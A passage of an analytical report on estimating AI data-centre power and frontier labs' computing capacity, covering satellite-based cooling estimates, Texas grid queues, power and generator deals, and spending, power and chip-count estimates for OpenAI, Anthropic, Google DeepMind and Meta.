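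144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The cooling capacity estimated from the images is within 1% of the figure in the permit. To convert it to IT power, an analyst still has to choose an overhead factor. The lower factor, 1.2, applies to Google's sites. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so the building's IT power should be between about 175 and 210 megawatts, a range of 20% even with a near-perfect measurement of the cooling.

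### From megawatts to chips

The final step is to divide the IT power by the power that each chip accounts for once it is installed:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per installed chip

A data centre needs more IT power per AI chip than the chip's own rating, because the chip's server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking, and the building has IT equipment outside the AI servers. For most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the rating by 1.74 to cover this other equipment. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would count as 1,740 watts, so 100 megawatts of IT power would be enough for about 57,500 such chips.

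When a company has disclosed the type and number of its chips, the researchers can work backwards to the power. They trust this more than counting cooling units, but they seldom have the information. Usually they infer the type of chip from the building's owner and opening date, allowing for a deployment lag of one quarter. For example, they assume that a Google building that opened in early 2026 holds a mix of two generations of Google's TPUs, and that a Microsoft building operating by the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200s.

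Epoch AI bases its records of which company owns which chips partly on its own data-centre estimates, and its xAI records entirely on them. Checking the estimates against these records could therefore be circular, so the researchers use only the parts that have an independent source.

How much compute a site gets from its power depends heavily on its chips. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, had 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100e. It estimated that OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had less power (824 megawatts) but more compute (1,019,000 H100e). Amazon fills its sites largely with its own Trainium chips, whereas Abilene uses Nvidia's. An analyst who knew New Carlisle's exact power but assumed it had the same chips as Abilene would estimate its compute at about 1.28 million H100e, 57%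 more than Epoch AI does.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site it estimates at 500 megawatts, that means an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 360 and 700 megawatts.

The direct evidence for the cooling model is encouraging but thin. In the two cases where the researchers obtained a true cooling capacity, of which Omaha appears to be one, the model was almost exactly right. At other sites, they compared its results with other reference figures, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of those figures. However, they had already used the same reference figures to adjust the model after finding larger errors, so its errors at new sites are probably larger. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that they could in principle be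 much larger, since the same equipment can remove from half to twice the predicted heat, depending on how the owner runs it.

For this reason the researchers try to find several sources for each site. They had six for Abilene, including direct reports of its capacity and their own calculations based on cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and the researchers judged 147 to be the most trustworthy and consistent figure. That is near the bottom of the range, and the midpoint, about 165 megawatts, is 12% higher. Still, the highest estimate was only 1.37 times the lowest, so any of the six would have been roughly right unless all of them were wrong in the same direction.

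At Colossus 1, the estimates matched the published capacity less closely. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations ranged from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. The site's capacity is hard to estimate because it uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which remove very different amounts of heat for their size.

The worst error Epoch AI has described came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook the units outside a Microsoft building for cooling towers, which evaporate water and can remove a great deal of heat with a few big fans. Their model therefore put the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of its size, and they later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. If the same mistake had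 made the estimate only 50% too high, they might well have accepted it.

The cooling model doesn't cover some buildings, including those of Amazon's standard design, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Estimates for these buildings have to come from permits, company statements or chip counts. This affects estimates for Anthropic more than for its rivals, since Anthropic is the main outside user of Amazon's largest AI sites. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power.

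Epoch AI's database also misses many data centres. On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, up from about 15% at its launch in November 2025. The 90% interval is wide, from 30% to 79%, because Epoch has to compare the known sites with an uncertain estimate of total chip sales. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, those that opened before 2024 are mostly outside the database's scope, and permits are harder to get in many countries outside the United States. A lab that spread its compute over many small sites would therefore look smaller in the database than one with the same compute in a few giant campuses.

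### Checking the early forecasts

At the launch in November 2025, Epoch AI predicted the month in 2026 when each of five sites would probably reach one gigawatt of facility power. The table compares those predictions with Epoch AI's later figures. The later figures are for IT power, so the last column multiplies them by 1.2 to 1.5, the range of overheads that Epoch AI now gives, to estimate facility power.

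| Site | Predicted month for 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 | Facility power, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January | 1,037 MW | 1.24–1.56 GW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February | 1,246 MW | 1.50–1.87 GW |
| Fayetteville, now Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March ("borderline") | 636 MW | 0.76–0.95 GW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May | 676 MW | 0.81–1.01 GW |
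| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July | 824 MW | 0.99–1.24 GW |

New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are clearly past a gigawatt, and Abilene almost certainly is. Fairwater Atlanta was still below a gigawatt eight months after its predicted date, and Prometheus probably was too. Colossus 2 was also late. In April, two months after it was due to reach a gigawatt, it had only about 560,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At the site's later ratio of compute to power, that much compute would need less than 500 megawatts of IT power.

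Epoch AI's forecasts of the amount of compute were more accurate. It had predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026 with 1.4 million H100e, and its estimate for late November was 1.475 million. It also expected the first phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin to open in March 2026, and later estimated that the site was running with about 450,000 H100e by mid-April. Both comparisons rely on Epoch AI's own later estimates, so they can reveal a delay but not an error shared by the forecast and the estimate. They suggest that such forecasts are more reliable for a site's eventual size than for its timetable, and that users should expect delays of several months.

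The measurements also aren't precise enough to determine which site is the largest. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second with 946. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 was first with 1,246. New equipment or a revised estimate could explain the change, but the 10% gap on November 6 was far smaller than the usual error.

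### Who is using the building

Even a perfect measurement of a site doesn't show which lab uses it. A hall full of Nvidia chips looks the same from above whether OpenAI or a bank is renting it, and cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon often keep secret which customer gets which building.

Outsiders often can't tell who uses a large data centre. Epoch AI's June 2026 table of the largest sites lists no user for CoreWeave's data centre in Denton, Texas, with about 250,000 H100e, or for the DayOne Nusajaya site in Malaysia, which was due to reach 490,000 by October. It lists neither a user nor a chip owner for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which was on course to become the world's most powerful in November 2027, with 3.5 million H100e. If a single frontier lab has rented that site, the lab's future compute is much larger than outsiders can currently show.

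Many sites also have more than one user. Microsoft shares Fairwater Atlanta with OpenAI, while SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic all use Colossus 2. The table doesn't show how the three divide Colossus 2. In Abilene, OpenAI's site and a planned expansion for Microsoft have separate entries, and attributing both to OpenAI would eventually overstate its capacity by about 1.5 million H100e.

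A data centre's tenant can also change. The table lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in every row back to September 2024, although Anthropic only agreed to rent the site in May 2026. The label describes the current user, so adding up the rows to estimate each lab's past compute would credit Anthropic with 100,000 H100e in 2024 that xAI was using to train its own models. To find out who was using a site at a given time, an analyst has to match the dates of suppliers' contracts and company announcements to the dates of the images.

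### How fast the largest site has grown

The tenant problem matters less for measuring the most computing power anyone has put in one place. Colossus 1 took the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e. New Carlisle had 300,000 by June 2025, Prometheus had 760,000 by May 2026, and Colossus 2 had nearly 1.5 million by the end of November. Epoch AI calculated in June that the record had doubled every seven months, and the November figure is almost exactly on that trend. The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024.

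At those rates, the largest site's compute grows about 3.3-fold a year and its power about 2.3-fold, so more efficient chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year.

The sites now under construction would not keep up this pace. The largest that Epoch AI expects by 2028 is Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power, less than twice what Colossus 2 has now. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would pass that level around August 2027. Either growth in the largest site will soon slow, or someone will build faster or bigger than expected from the permits and images so far. A slowdown would not necessarily hold back any lab, since a lab can rent several sites at once, and the owner of a giant data centre can split it among many jobs and customers instead of using it for a single training run.

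## Power contracts, grid requests and generator orders

The owner of a large data centre has to arrange electricity years before the site opens, so energy records can reveal plans earlier than satellite images can. Epoch AI estimates that a site needing more than a gigawatt takes one to three years to build, and a very large power plant two to three. Historically, the largest US plants took two to six years. But plans made that early are also easy to drop, so the most important factor in interpreting these records is how much the buyer would lose by cancelling.

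| Trace | Who publishes it | What it gives | How far ahead | What binds the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Grid operator, usually as a total without names | Megawatts requested, planned start date | One to seven years | A small deposit |
| Utility filing for one customer | Utility, to its state regulator | Megawatts of new power plants | Three to five years | A long supply contract |
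| Power purchase agreement | Usually the seller, to its investors | Megawatts and years of supply | Up to about four years | A long purchase contract |
| On-site turbine permit | Local or state air regulator | Number and capacity of turbines | Months to two years | Nothing, since a permit only allows the owner to run them |
| Generator order | Often nobody, unless a listed company considers it important to investors | Megawatts, sometimes the price | Up to about two years | Money already committed, though the buyer may be able to resell |

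### Why grid queues overstate demand

Anyone who wants to connect a large site to the grid asks the local utility for a specific amount of power. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, tracks requests for 75 megawatts or more. These totalled 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 226 by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT's chief executive told state senators that the total was about 474 gigawatts by June 2026, nearly 90% of it for data centres (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). Demand on ERCOT's grid peaked at a record 91.1 gigawatts on July 22, 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026).

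One reason for the gap is that developers request power for the same project from several utilities. They don't know which utility can connect them soonest, and a place in the queue is cheap, so they apply to several and build wherever the answer comes first. If a developer files a 500-megawatt project with four utilities, the queues grow by 2,000 megawatts but demand can grow by only 500. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* attributes many of the Texas requests to "phantom" loads of this kind, from big cloud companies shopping around for sites. Duplicates are harder to spot when rival developers file separate requests for sites they hope to rent to the same tenant, because the requests are under different names.

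Most requests are also at a very early stage. In April 2026 ERCOT (2026) divided a queue of 445.8 gigawatts as follows:

| Stage | Gigawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Further connection requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Seen operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The first row covers projects that have not given ERCOT enough information to begin a review, plus any megawatts it reviewed but did not approve. Even the last row is generous, because it adds up each site's highest demand to date, and the sites may have peaked at different times. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) gives a stricter figure for March. By then ERCOT had approved 9,042 megawatts to switch on, and the approved sites' peaks for the month added up to 3,883 megawatts, or 43% of the approved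 amount.

### How much of a request turns into load

Most of these projects aren't due yet, so the table doesn't show a 1.3% success rate. At a meeting in October 2025, ERCOT reported planned start dates running to the end of 2031, with most by the second quarter of 2028 (Henry, in *Large Load Update*). A fair completion rate has to be based on projects whose start date has passed.

ERCOT's *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) found that data centres due to open in 2022–2024 drew 49.8% of the power they had requested. Some projects have no signed contract, but an officer of the utility vouches for them in writing. Of the load from these "officer letter" projects due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. New large loads of all kinds started about 220 days late on average.

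ERCOT multiplies the two rates to discount a data centre that has only an officer letter:

expected load = request × 55.4% × 49.8%

A 100-megawatt request counts as 27.6 megawatts in the worked example from ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), while a project with a signed contract counts in full.

The discount may be too large. ERCOT checked the 2024 projects only two months after the year ended, and the average delay was seven months, so some of the missing 44.6% was probably late rather than cancelled. And if the 49.8% already includes data centres that never opened, multiplying the rates counts the same failures twice.

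The discount is almost certainly too small for the present queue, though. Applied to the roughly 427 gigawatts of data-centre requests in June 2026, it would leave 118 gigawatts, more than the record demand of the Texas grid. The rates come from projects that a utility had already vouched for, when the queue was much shorter, and most of today's requests haven't reached that stage.

ERCOT doesn't believe its own unadjusted totals either. Its preliminary forecast, built from utilities' data as a 2025 state law required, puts peak demand at 367.8 gigawatts in 2032. ERCOT's chief executive said the forecast was higher than the growth expected, and in May ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered two ways to reduce it. ERCOT could apply a newer completion rate or, as it preferred, count only the projects that qualified for "Batch Zero", a joint study that will allot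 each project megawatts for each year from 2028 to 2032.

Batch Zero shows how quickly a queue shrinks when the operator asks for evidence. By late July, projects totalling 274 gigawatts had dropped out for lack of a qualifying study and another 20 gigawatts for lack of a technical model. About 205 gigawatts remained eligible, according to Vegas. Those projects had to post $50,000 per megawatt as security, or $50 million for a gigawatt. That is still only half a per cent or less of the $10–30 billion investment that Epoch AI associates with sites of that size.

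On August 3 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of the applicants. ERCOT (2026) suspended Batch Zero and stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more, so a building in Texas could have looked finished from above that month and still had no permission to draw power from the grid. Nexithon Technologies reports that 433 of the 465 projects ERCOT questioned replied, and that ERCOT went back to 80% of the developers with more questions. Many had not proved that they controlled their land or that they had ordered equipment. It was also often unclear which companies were affiliated, which an auditor would need to know to find duplicates. ERCOT plans to file its results on December 10, 2026 (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

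Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reports a much lower completion rate of 13%, but this is for power plants and batteries asking to supply the grid, not for data centres. It is the share of capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 that was operating by the end of 2025.

### Power for a named buyer

A utility that wants to build power plants for one huge customer usually needs its regulator's consent, because other customers could end up paying if that customer leaves. The application is public and links a specific amount of power to a specific site. In autumn 2024, Entergy Louisiana asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants totalling 2,262 megawatts, mainly to serve a data centre in Richland Parish. In December 2024, Meta announced that the data centre was its own, and it later named the site Hyperion. The commission approved the plants in August 2025.

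That is far better evidence than a place in a queue, since Meta had signed a 15-year supply contract and Entergy was about to spend billions of dollars. But 2,262 megawatts is the capacity of the plants, not the data centre's demand. A utility needs spare capacity for breakdowns, and its plants also serve other customers. Epoch AI describes Hyperion as a cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts, due in late 2029 or 2030. An analyst who took the plants' full capacity as the site's power could overstate it by up to half. Meta was also arranging power four to five years before it expected to have the whole cluster, and by then it will have replaced its current models several times.

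Power purchase agreements are contracts to buy a plant's output for many years, and they are weaker evidence about any particular site. In September 2024 Constellation Energy announced that Microsoft would buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor closed in 2019 and has a capacity of about 835 megawatts. Restarting an old plant can avoid the long wait for a new one. Constellation first aimed to restart the reactor in 2028 and later moved the target up to 2027.

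The reactor will feed the regional grid, however, and Microsoft agreed to buy its carbon-free output to match the electricity that data centres in the region use. Some of those data centres were already running, so the 835 megawatts could represent new compute, cleaner power for old compute, or a mixture. The contract also does not show whose models, if any, would run on that power.

### The Memphis turbines

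Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. The Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), from a group that campaigns on data centres' pollution, counts 177 gigawatts of gas capacity planned for this purpose, though presumably many of these plans will fail. A site that makes all its own electricity may never join a grid queue, so queues can miss real projects as well as include ones that won't be built.

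Gas turbines need air permits, which in principle reveal how much power a site can generate. The best-known test is xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, the data centre that Anthropic now rents. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center then published aerial photographs showing 35, with a combined capacity of about 421 megawatts. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were switched on, but thermal images taken for the group in April showed at least 33 giving off heat. xAI replied that its temporary generators complied with all applicable laws, and local officials had said that turbines on site for less than a year needed no permit. In July the county approved 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 megawatts. xAI still faces a lawsuit over gas turbines at its Memphis site.

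Neither the permitted turbine capacity nor the total on the site was a reliable basis for estimating compute. The permit left out more than 40% of the turbine capacity on the site. Colossus 1 needs around 300 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, so the turbines' combined capacity overstated demand by about 40%, even before counting the power it drew from the grid. The thermal images established that the extra turbines were running, but not how much power each one was producing, because a turbine at part load is also hot.

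### Anthropic's generator purchase

In late September 2026, the investment bank Piper Sandler announced that it had advised OnePWR Solutions, a Texas power supplier, on a $3.4 billion sale to a "frontier AI lab" (Hong, 2026, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*). Outsiders could see the price and the type of buyer, but not the lab's name. On November 8, the *Financial Times* identified Anthropic as the buyer and reported that the deal covered 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, which it called the largest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company.

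Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, says that OnePWR had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier and then needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic had first planned only to buy electricity from OnePWR, but it took over the orders and the installation work instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* points out that this spared Anthropic from joining the back of Caterpillar's queue with a new order.

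The generators should become available by about the end of 2028. How much compute they could run depends on the building's overheads and on the chips. If all 1.7 gigawatts went to one kind of site at full load, dividing by the usual overhead factor of 1.2 to 1.4 would leave 1.2–1.4 gigawatts of IT power. The rest of the calculation can borrow the ratios of compute to power at two existing sites:

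| Chips | H100e per megawatt of IT power | Compute from 1.7 GW of generators |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's, as at New Carlisle | about 790 | 1.0–1.1 million H100e |
| Nvidia's, as at Abilene | about 1,240 | 1.5–1.8 million H100e |

Chips installed in 2028 will do more with the same power. If compute per watt keeps growing by about 1.4 times a year, as it has at the largest sites, two years of growth would roughly double these figures, to between 1.9 and 3.5 million H100e. But a site that relies on its own generators has to keep some in reserve, and holding back a fifth would reduce the range to about 1.5–2.8 million. A model trained on this compute would probably appear in 2029, or a little sooner if the first machines arrive early.

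The 1.7 gigawatts of generators may not represent extra compute, though. Nobody has reported where they will go, and they may power data centres that Anthropic has already contracted for. The Better Data Center Project starts from a press tally of about 15 gigawatts of Anthropic contracts and can match only 5.9–9.6 gigawatts to particular sites. It expects about 2.5 gigawatts of Anthropic's power to come from on-site gas. The generators could easily be for the contracts with no known site, and adding them to the total would then count the same capacity twice.

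### Does a rush for power reveal a hidden model?

Some observers see a lab's sudden rush to secure electricity as a sign that its leaders are privately confident. They argue that the leaders see unreleased models before anyone else does, and wouldn't spend billions of dollars on generators unless those models were very good.

Anthropic may have bought early for a more ordinary reason. In its prospectus, quoted by Hong, the company explains that data centres take longer to arrange than chips but make up a smaller share of the cost of computing. It can therefore secure the buildings early and delay the larger spending on chips until it knows better what it needs. The same reasoning applies to power. The generators cost $2 million a megawatt, and the whole purchase equals about 0.4% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments. At that price it can make sense to buy power the company may not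 need, because running short would leave far more expensive chips idle.

Longer waits for equipment also bring orders forward. If the wait for a generator grows from two years to four, a company that needs one in 2030 has to order it in 2026 instead of 2028, even if its plans haven't changed. If many companies did this at once, it would look like new confidence. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model, so some earlier ordering should happen as labs grow, whatever their models can do.

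Part of the surge in forecast Texas demand comes from a change in how it was counted. Between ERCOT's 2024 and 2025 forecasts, expected data-centre demand in 2030 rose from 29.6 to 78.0 gigawatts. Vegas and colleagues report that the number of utilities answering ERCOT's survey also rose, from 7 to 17, and that most of the new growth came from officer letters. Because the total includes so many developers with no lab as a tenant, a frontier lab's private results can't explain much of it.

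The OnePWR deal fits the confidence theory better, because a lab put its own money into it. But the timing was largely set by OnePWR, which had chosen the quantity two years earlier and was now short of cash. Anthropic also had a visible reason to want power, since it was already spending about $5 billion a quarter on compute rented at short notice. It would probably have bought the generators even without a breakthrough, as long as its next model was as useful to customers as the last one.

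Energy deals would be better evidence of a hidden advance if one lab's firm purchases jumped well ahead of its rivals' while its sales stayed flat, and if it paid extra to get power within months instead of years. Even then, the deals would show only what the lab's leaders believed. Labs have contracted for power to run the compute they expect to want in one to ten years, and Anthropic has said it will decide on many of the chips later.

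## Estimating a lab's total computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several suppliers at once, so no single contract, building or power plant gives either lab's total compute. Outsiders can estimate the total by three routes:

- The chip route starts from the chips that manufacturers have sold, shares them out among the companies that bought them, and estimates how many are running and how many of those the lab gets to use.
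- The power route multiplies the lab's electrical capacity by the compute that each megawatt supports.
- The spending route divides the lab's cloud bill by the price of renting one H100, or its equivalent, for an hour.

As formulas:

H100e = chips owned (in H100e) × share running × lab's share of the running chips

H100e = IT power in megawatts × H100e per megawatt

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

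The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which uses all three. It gives each uncertain input a range, repeatedly draws random values from these ranges, and reports the median result and the interval that holds the middle 90%. Epoch AI says some of the ranges involve guesswork, so the intervals reflect the researchers' judgement rather than the size of their past errors.

### OpenAI, from power and from spending

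OpenAI is the easiest case because it is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its power capacity year by year. Epoch AI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 and gives a 90% chance that the figure refers to IT power. If it referred to facility power, OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low. Allowing for rounding and other errors raises the median estimate slightly, to 1.95 gigawatts.

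The compute in those megawatts depends on the chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs 1,453 watts once its share of the other IT equipment is included, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. Outsiders don't know OpenAI's exact mix. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, which works out at roughly 890 H100e per megawatt for the whole fleet:

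1,950 MW × 890 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e

The 90% interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A longer deployment lag would lower the estimate, because fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 would be Blackwells.

The spending route starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 total by a rental price would give something like OpenAI's average fleet during the year, which was much smaller than its fleet in December. The formula needs the rate of spending at the end of the year. If spending grew smoothly at the pace of those two totals, it had reached about $24.4 billion a year by then. Epoch AI's spending model gives a median of 1.64 million H100e, which at that rate implies a price of about $1.70 an hour:

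$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760) ≈ 1.64 million H100e

That price is believable. One-year H100 rentals cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, and in August 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis found three-year contracts at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour.

The two estimates for the end of 2025 differ by 6%, but the close match is partly luck. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figure because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for that exact date, while the spending figure also requires assumptions about growth and prices.

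Both estimates probably exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that counting them would add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. Anthropic's totals include the equivalent chips at Amazon, Google and Microsoft because Anthropic pays for them. OpenAI therefore looks somewhat smaller in comparisons with Anthropic than it would if both labs' chips were counted the same way.

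### Anthropic, from a rival's memo

For the end of 2024, the spending route is the only one available for Anthropic. The Information reported that the company spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI puts its rate of spending at the turn of the year at $3.58 billion, and assumes a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

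The interval is 145,000 to 298,000.

Epoch AI switches to power for its end-of-2025 estimate. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that figure because, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, it was promoting its lead. Epoch AI therefore uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, with a median of 1.377 gigawatts.

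Anthropic's compute per megawatt is lower than it would be with the newest Nvidia chips, because about half its power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that these provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, against 977 for the rest of the fleet. The blend comes to 865:

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million. The result depends much less on the chip mix than on the memo's gigawatt figure. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%, while an error in the gigawatt figure changes it proportionally.

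Amazon's sites offer a partial check on the total. Epoch AI's satellite work suggests that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips at two campuses, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. A total far below 800,000 H100e is therefore hard to believe, but the true figure could still be 900,000 or 1.4 million.

### The gap between Anthropic's spending and its power

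Anthropic's reported cloud bill in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, yet according to the memo, Anthropic finished the year with about 74% as much power as OpenAI. Epoch AI lists several possible reasons for this difference without choosing between them. Anthropic's later accounts make it possible to narrow them down.

A surge in Anthropic's spending late in 2025 would make the annual bill understate its December fleet, but this explains very little of the gap. To close it, Anthropic would have had to be spending about $18 billion a year by December. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 as $8.9 billion. Forlini puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter, or about $13 billion a year. Since the bill was rising fast, the December rate was probably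 nearer $11 billion. Smooth growth between the 2024 and 2025 totals gives much the same figure.

Cheaper chips could explain more. At $11 billion a year, a fleet of 1.19 million H100e costs about $1.05 an hour per H100e, nearly 40% less than the $1.70 implied for OpenAI. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, so a discount of that size is possible for a lab that relies on Amazon's and Google's own chips. But the TPUv7 was still new at the end of 2025, and a cloud company doesn't have to pass its savings on to customers.

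The memo may also have compared Anthropic's facility power, 1.4 gigawatts, with OpenAI's IT power. In that case, Anthropic's IT power was only 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts, or 53–63% of OpenAI's, which would close about half the gap. Bias in the memo wouldn't explain the gap, because OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, and correcting for that would widen it.

Cheap chips and a loose definition of power could together account for all of it. They also suggest that Anthropic's true total was probably below 1.19 million H100e. $11 billion a year rents about 740,000 H100e at $1.70 an hour, or about 940,000 at $1.34, the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta's long contracts.

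The choice of method affects estimates of Anthropic's growth rate as well as its size. Epoch AI's medians show its compute growing 5.7-fold during 2025, but some of that growth may come from a change of method, because the starting figure is based on spending and the final one on power. Using spending for both gives roughly 3.5- to 4.5-fold growth.

Other outside estimates don't resolve the matter. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts Anthropic at 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 but says its timing could be imprecise. That would mean Anthropic had more power than OpenAI while spending less than half as much, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI was well ahead.

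### Labs inside larger companies

Google and Meta own most of their chips, so they have no cloud bill that covers their AI labs' compute, and neither publishes its lab's power use. Outsiders therefore have to estimate that compute from chip counts, which Epoch AI does in three stages. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes the first stage, estimating the number of chips sold from manufacturers' earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Epoch AI then divides those chips among the buyers in its chip-owner estimates, and estimates how much of each buyer's fleet goes to a frontier lab in its chip-user estimates.

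The deployment lag matters a great deal because chip sales are growing fast. Epoch AI counts a chip as running once the lag has passed since its sale. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, up from about 16 million three months earlier and about 12 million three months before that. So a lag of one quarter means that 80% of the chips were running at the end of the year, and a lag of two quarters means only 60% were.

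Using one average lag for every chip also introduces an error. Suppose the total number of chips sold triples each year, and two-thirds of chips wait a year before they are used while the rest start running immediately. The average wait is eight months, which would put 48% of chips in operation. The true share is 56%, because a third of the newest chips are already running and the average lag counts none of them.

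For Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, the calculation has four steps:

1. Google owned about 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and 1.2 million of Nvidia chips, or about 5 million in all.
2. About 69% of them were running, which leaves 3.4 million.
3. Half of those served Google's cloud business, and DeepMind's models used perhaps 35% of that half. They used perhaps 57% of the other half.
4. DeepMind's overall share was therefore about 46%, or 1.58 million H100e.

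The interval runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million, mostly because of uncertainty in the third step, estimating DeepMind's share of the fleet. Epoch AI puts that share between 32% and 67%, while its high estimate of the fleet Google owned is only 1.4 times its low estimate.

Google's chief financial officer said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025, but did not specify whether that meant half the power, money or processing speed. The split also doesn't separate frontier AI from other work, because the cloud business includes companies that pay to use DeepMind's Gemini models, and the other half includes search and advertising systems that have little to do with frontier AI. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training work alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with an even split, because adding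 consumer use of Gemini could leave almost nothing for Google's other internal products.

Alphabet, Google's parent, also reports a category of costs that it says mainly reflects shared AI research, which came to $16.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Google pays less for each unit of compute because it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so DeepMind could well have had more research compute than OpenAI. But Alphabet's category also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Google doesn't publish the breakdown.

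Meta's AI lab also uses only part of the company's computing power. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running, but many of those were used to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the lab used 52% of the running chips, with a range of 33% to 81%. It bases this estimate, which it calls "vibe-sy", on analysts' remarks and SemiAnalysis's models. Adding about 91,000 H100e of rented compute brings the lab's total to roughly 1.0 million H100e, with an interval of 0.6 to 1.6 million.

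A supplier's accounts are good evidence that the rented part of Meta's computing power is small. Meta had signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, worth about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers made up 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue, and no other customer made up more than 10%. The two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta was paying at most $800 million a year, and at least two-thirds of the contract had not yet started.

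### SpaceXAI and the five labs compared

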